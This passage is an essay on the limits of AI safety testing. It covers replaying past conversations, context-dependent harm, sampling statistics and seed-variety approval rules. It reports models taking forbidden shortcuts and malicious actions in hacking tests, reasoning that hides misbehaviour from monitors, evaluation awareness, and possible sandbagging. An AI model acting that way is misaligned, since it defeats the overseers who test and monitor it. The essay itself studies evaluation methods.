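A purpose-built test suggested a larger improvement. On very hard hacking problems with a forbidden shortcut, Sol tried the shortcut in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. The two results concern different behaviour, but a developer who had only the hacking test might have expected the problem to disappear from everyday work too.

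Some of the 53% fall could be a fall in detection, because the monitor relies on the model's written reasoning and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to reveal misbehaviour. Destructive actions, though, are often visible without the reasoning. The 53% is also harder to interpret because Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. The original sessions came from a mixture of models, so their lower rate doesn't prove that Astra could tell the tasks were simulated. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model's reasoning showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol.

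All of these results come from OpenAI, which developed the method and holds the private data. Williams and colleagues encourage other developers to measure how well public conversations predict the behaviour of their own models.

### What past conversations leave out

Past conversations can't include a new product, a new tool or a kind of work that earlier models couldn't do, just as a sample of last season's fields can't include land that farmers hadn't yet ploughed. They may also include few examples of some existing uses. In difficult simulated hacking exercises run by the UK AI Security Institute, Astra took malicious actions outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention whether internet access was allowed. Replaying ordinary coding work would probably reveal little about this behaviour, because few of the tasks resemble those exercises.

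This method also cannot forecast rare failures. In OpenAI's experiments, the limit was about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million, but it would occur about 100 times a month in a service with a billion monthly conversations. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting the estimated rates. That would help with rare failures in situations already on record, but not in situations that have never occurred.

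The simulation stops after one reply, although for a coding agent that reply can include many tool calls. The sample can include long conversations, but the old model wrote the earlier replies in them, so the replay cannot test whether the new model would gradually have led the user towards a delusion. In preliminary experiments, simulating several further turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts, but this may not hold for harms that take many turns to develop. Simulating further turns would also introduce errors, because a simulated user does not behave exactly like a real one.

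People also change how they work when they get a better tool. Farmers in India and Pakistan gave the new wheats of the 1960s more fertilizer and water, so a trial using the previous season's farming practices would have misjudged their yields. Users may give a more capable model longer tasks and check its work less, and attackers will look for its particular weaknesses. A developer can record the resulting conversations only after the model is in use.

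## Whether one safety verdict can cover every deployment

Developers have to decide whether to release a model before they have any record of its use, and they often make one decision for all its uses. A sceptic can argue that no set of tests supports such a decision:

1. A model's measured safety depends on the model and the context together.
2. People will use the model in contexts that nobody has tested.
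3. Nobody can infer its behaviour in those contexts from its behaviour in the tested ones.

If all three premises hold, a result from before release gives little assurance about the model in use.

### Harm that depends on facts the model lacks

In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that, with a few exceptions, questions about AI safety can't be answered without a specified context. Suppose a user asks a model for an email that tells an employee about an urgent deadline and asks them to open an attachment. The email could be ordinary office correspondence or phishing, depending on the attachment. The attachment is not given to the model, so the model could rule out phishing only by refusing to write emails.

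Unlike in the interactions described so far, the model writes the same email in both cases, and the context changes the email's effect. A model could therefore show no interaction in a trial yet be harmless in one deployment and harmful in another.

Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for material that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as sexual images of children. They also say their argument is mainly about misuse and applies less strongly to accidents and bias.

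*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, restates the case. An attacker can divide a phishing campaign into steps that look harmless separately, such as scanning social media profiles and writing messages. Only the attacker's own software contains the whole plan. A model with access to more of the user's personal data could judge intentions better, but this would create new security risks. The essay acknowledges that training models to behave well has reduced harmful outputs and hinders casual attackers.

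Kapoor and Narayanan have since shifted their position a little. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (September 2026), they conceded that they had paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies develop and evaluate models. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes alignment as one part of a broad portfolio of defences.

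The phishing example is a convincing argument against safety guarantees, but a weaker one against trying to make the model safer. A model that refuses obvious attacks still prevents some harm, and a company can supply some of the missing context by checking who its customers are. The reply *AI safety is sometimes a model property* similarly argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it.

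### Lasting differences between models

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, support the first premise with a more general argument. They write deployed behaviour as a function of three things:

**behaviour = f(model, scaffold, rest of the deployment context)**

They imagine two medical services that use the same model. One passes a doctor's question about a drug interaction straight to the model. The other makes the model ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. No test of the model alone could detect this difference in behavior.

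They also tested three leading models in four scaffolds, with 180 transcripts in all. One scaffold instructed the model to help users check its answers. This instruction raised one model's score for doing so to the maximum but had no measurable effect on another's. The scoring scale had only three levels, so it could have hidden a small change. Even so, a scaffold that works on one model may not work on another.

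The first premise is therefore true, but models can still differ consistently across deployments, just as crop varieties can differ consistently across environments despite interaction. In Gringras's trial, for example, Opus 4.6 stayed ahead of the other four fully tested models in all four set-ups. That result helps a business choose between models, but it doesn't show that any of them is safe enough to release.

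### Release for tested uses only

A developer can try to make the second premise false by restricting use to the contexts it has tested. Engineers already do this elsewhere. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) explain that traditional safety engineering assesses a system in its context of use. For a self-driving car, this is the operational design domain, which specifies conditions such as road layout, speed limits and weather.

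An AI developer could similarly sell a model only as an assistant for insurance claims, with one system prompt, two languages and a fixed set of tools. Users could still type anything, but the developer would have far fewer contexts to test. The restriction lasts only as long as the developer can enforce it. Business customers who build their own products usually choose the prompt and tools themselves, and anyone who downloads an open model can deploy it however they like.

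Organisations could also extend a system's use in stages. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay predicts that they will trust a system with consequential decisions only after it has performed reliably in less critical ones. This is sensible, but it relies on the kind of inference that the third premise rules out. A model that handles small refunds well may handle large loans differently. Each new stage is therefore a test, and the organisation needs a way to limit the damage if the model fails.

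### Inference from related contexts

The third premise is too strong. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, give the example of a system that answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions correctly. Testers can expect a similar result on other questions from the same set, but they can't assume it for real tasks, which don't come from that set.

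Many deployments fall between these extremes. OpenAI's replay of past conversations predicted the direction of most large changes in disallowed content, but the old and new models served much the same users in the same product. In the Bangladeshi rice trials, by contrast, accounting for differences in how varieties respond to weather and soil barely improved predictions for new sites and years.

A more defensible premise is that testers can infer behaviour in a new context only to the extent that they have evidence that results carry over between contexts of that kind. The sceptic's conclusion then applies to some results more than others. For example, a chat test may give good assurance about next month's chats but almost none about an agent with access to a bank account.

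### What different safety claims require

How much assurance a test gives also depends on the claim that the developer wants to make.

| Claim about a model | Evidence needed | Similar claim about a crop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It can do this | One context in which it does | The variety can yield 12 tonnes per hectare |
| It does this at a certain rate | A representative sample of use | The variety averages 8 tonnes on farms |
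| It will not do this | Every context, or an argument from how the system works | The variety never yields less than 5 tonnes |

If a model clearly succeeds at a task, often enough to rule out luck, then it can do that task, but a failure doesn't show that it can't. Barnett and Thiergart cite a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software vulnerabilities. With a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% when allowed several. They conclude that evaluations give lower bounds on ability but not upper bounds.

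A claim about how often a model fails needs a sample that represents actual use, and it no longer applies when use changes. Even a very large sample cannot guarantee that the model never fails. If testers draw 300 contexts at random and see no failures, they can be 95% confident that the model fails in less than about 1% of contexts. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of contexts tested, so lowering it to one in a million would take about three million contexts with no failures.

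To say that something will never happen, a developer usually needs a different kind of evidence. A model with no connection to a payment system can't send money, whatever a user writes. If it does have a connection, ordinary software can block every transfer above £1,000. Engineers then have to verify that these restrictions work, instead of testing every possible conversation. This check is necessary because descriptions of a system can be mistaken. In the Claude incidents described earlier, the instructions wrongly said that the models had no internet access.

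Developers also argue that a model won't cause a particular harm because it isn't capable of it. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, list three assumptions behind this argument:

- The evaluators have thought of every route to the harm.
- A model that fails the test task must also fail the real one.
- The evaluators have drawn out the model's full ability.

The second assumption is easy to overlook. Suppose testers find that a model can't write a certain kind of malicious program from scratch. That finding gives little reassurance if the model could adapt an existing one.

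Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators could perhaps justify these assumptions for misuse by people, but they currently see no way to justify them for a model that acts on its own. Such a model might find routes that people haven't considered, or deliberately do badly on the test. Evaluators can also give a model a chance to misbehave when it appears to be unobserved. They learn something important if it misbehaves, but they can't conclude that it is safe just because it doesn't.

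In their view, regulators should not accept evaluations as an argument for safety unless the developer justifies the assumptions behind them. This standard is reasonable for catastrophic harm, which is their subject. For everyday harms such as occasional rudeness or wrong refusals, a failure rate estimated from a good sample is usually enough.

### Contexts chosen by an attacker

The rate of harmful answers in ordinary use is an average across contexts, weighted by how common each one is. An attacker changes those weights by looking for contexts where the model fails and using them repeatedly.

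Suppose two models face 1,000 equally common contexts. Model A gives harmful answers 60% of the time in one context and never in the others. Model B gives them 0.5% of the time in every context. The averages are 0.06% for A and 0.5% for B, so ordinary users get about eight times as many harmful answers from B.

An attacker who tries contexts at random needs about 1,670 attempts on average to get a first harmful answer from A, compared with 200 from B. But the attacker then knows a context where A fails and needs fewer than two attempts for each further answer. A hundred harmful answers therefore take about 1,830 attempts with A and 20,000 with B. A is safer on average but much easier to exploit repeatedly, and the first attacker can tell others which context to use.

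The closest equivalent in farming is disease, which, unlike bad weather, can adapt to a variety's weaknesses. A rust fungus can evolve a strain that overcomes the resistance of a widely grown wheat, making the wheat susceptible even though it hasn't changed.

Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators could in principle assess misuse, provided they are better than attackers at finding weaknesses. A developer can give evaluators some advantages by providing a version without safety training and letting them fine-tune it (train it further for a particular purpose), while the public gets only monitored access. Those advantages mostly disappear if the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) or someone steals them.

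Narayanan and Kapoor think testers who attack a model should stop asking whether people can misuse it, because they always can. They recommend using such tests to give early warning of what attackers are becoming able to do, so that others can strengthen defences such as email scanners. They would also prefer outsiders to lead the work, because developers have a reason not to look for powerful attacks. A developer that finds one it can't prevent has to admit that it is releasing the model anyway.

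### Approval of a crop variety

Seed authorities also make a single decision about each variety, but they don't require it to do well everywhere. Under *Council Directive 2002/53/EC* (2002), which sets the rules for the EU's common catalogue of varieties, a candidate must have satisfactory value for cultivation and use. This means it must clearly improve on varieties already in the national catalogue, "at least as far as production in any given region is concerned", so a variety can qualify on its performance in one region. The directive exempts some grasses from this test. In June 2026, the EU's Council and Parliament provisionally agreed on a major overhaul of the seed rules, according to EUbusiness' *EU reaches provisional deal on new rules for plant reproductive material* (2026).

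The British test also compares candidates with varieties already listed, normally over at least two years, according to the Animal and Plant Health Agency's *VCU protocols and procedures for testing agricultural crops* (2015, updated September 2026). *Cereals National Listing*, from Scotland's agricultural science agency, SASA, explains that officials consider a variety's qualities as a whole, so strengths can offset weaknesses. That would be a poor rule for AI safety, because a model's low bias doesn't make up for its help with a weapon.

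*Great Britain and Northern Ireland Variety List Trials* gives 17 sites for winter wheat, 12 for spring barley, four for winter oats and one for winter triticale, a cross between wheat and rye. If the variance ratios from the West German cereal trials applied, two years of trials with three plots per site would give a heritability of 0.78 with 17 sites and 0.38 with one.

Officials can accept such weak evidence for a minor crop because a farmer who chooses a poor variety loses only some yield and can buy another the next year. Under the *Procedures for DUS and VCU official supervision trials audit* (2024), the authorities also audit 10% of trials for major species and 5% for minor ones to check how operators run them.

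Approval only allows companies to sell the seed. BioSS, a Scottish statistics group that handles data from the wheat, barley and oat trials, distinguishes approval from the Recommended List trials, which give growers further information. AHDB, which publishes the list for cereals, gives yields by region and can recommend a variety for only some regions. It also keeps testing recommended varieties, so it can drop one that loses its disease resistance.

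An AI developer could separate the two decisions in the same way, by releasing a model generally but recommending it only for uses in which it has performed well. This would work better against ordinary errors than against catastrophic misuse, since attackers don't follow recommendations.

### Rules for testing AI models

AI rules focus more on dangerous abilities than on average performance. Barnett and Thiergart describe a procedure common to the early safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Evaluators identify ways a model could cause serious harm, design tasks that test the abilities involved, and try to get the model to do them. If it succeeds, the developer must reduce the risk before continuing with training or release. Unlike seed officials, evaluators don't ask whether the new model is better than existing ones.

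The code of practice for general-purpose AI models that the European Commission published in July 2025 covers context in more detail. It is voluntary, and its safety chapter is for developers of the most advanced models. Those who sign agree to test with scaffolds and tools equivalent to the ones they expect in use, and to match realistic attackers' efforts to draw out dangerous abilities. They must also explain why they consider the risks acceptable and what could invalidate that judgement, much as Barnett and Thiergart recommend.

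The code also has a rough equivalent of a check variety, which is a reference model that has already met the code's conditions. Developers can omit some of the work if they show that a new model is at least about as safe as the reference model. But the code sets no minimum number of set-ups, so a developer could satisfy the requirement for realistic tools with one carefully built agent test, which would not show how much the result varies between agents.

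### Updates after approval

A seed authority can rely on an old trial because the variety stays nearly the same. In seed law, a stable variety is one that still matches its description after repeated propagation, even if its yields vary widely. If a breeder crosses an approved wheat with another to add disease resistance, the result is a new variety and needs its own trials.

An AI model can change while keeping the same name. Its developer may train it further or alter the system prompt, and business customers may fine-tune it on their own data. The equivalent of the seed rule would treat every altered version as a new candidate, but running a full set of tests for each small update would be impractical.

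The EU code requires developers to update their safety report when something material changes. Further training, new tools, more computing power for each answer, or a change in how people use the model can trigger an update. Developers must also update the report for their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

Companies have set their own triggers for reassessing a model. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required a new assessment after roughly a fourfold increase in effective computing power, or after six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 also covers changes in deployment, such as allowing customers to fine-tune a model, if the earlier findings would no longer apply. Deployment triggers are necessary because a model's risks can change while its weights stay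 the same. GPT-4 Turbo's rise from 5% to 71%, for example, came entirely from a new scaffold.

For smaller updates, a developer could run the old version as a check beside the new one in a fixed set of contexts and compare their results in each. This would detect many of the update's unintended effects, but the set needs new contexts from time to time. Otherwise, developers may gradually tune their models to the existing contexts, and the tests will miss new uses.
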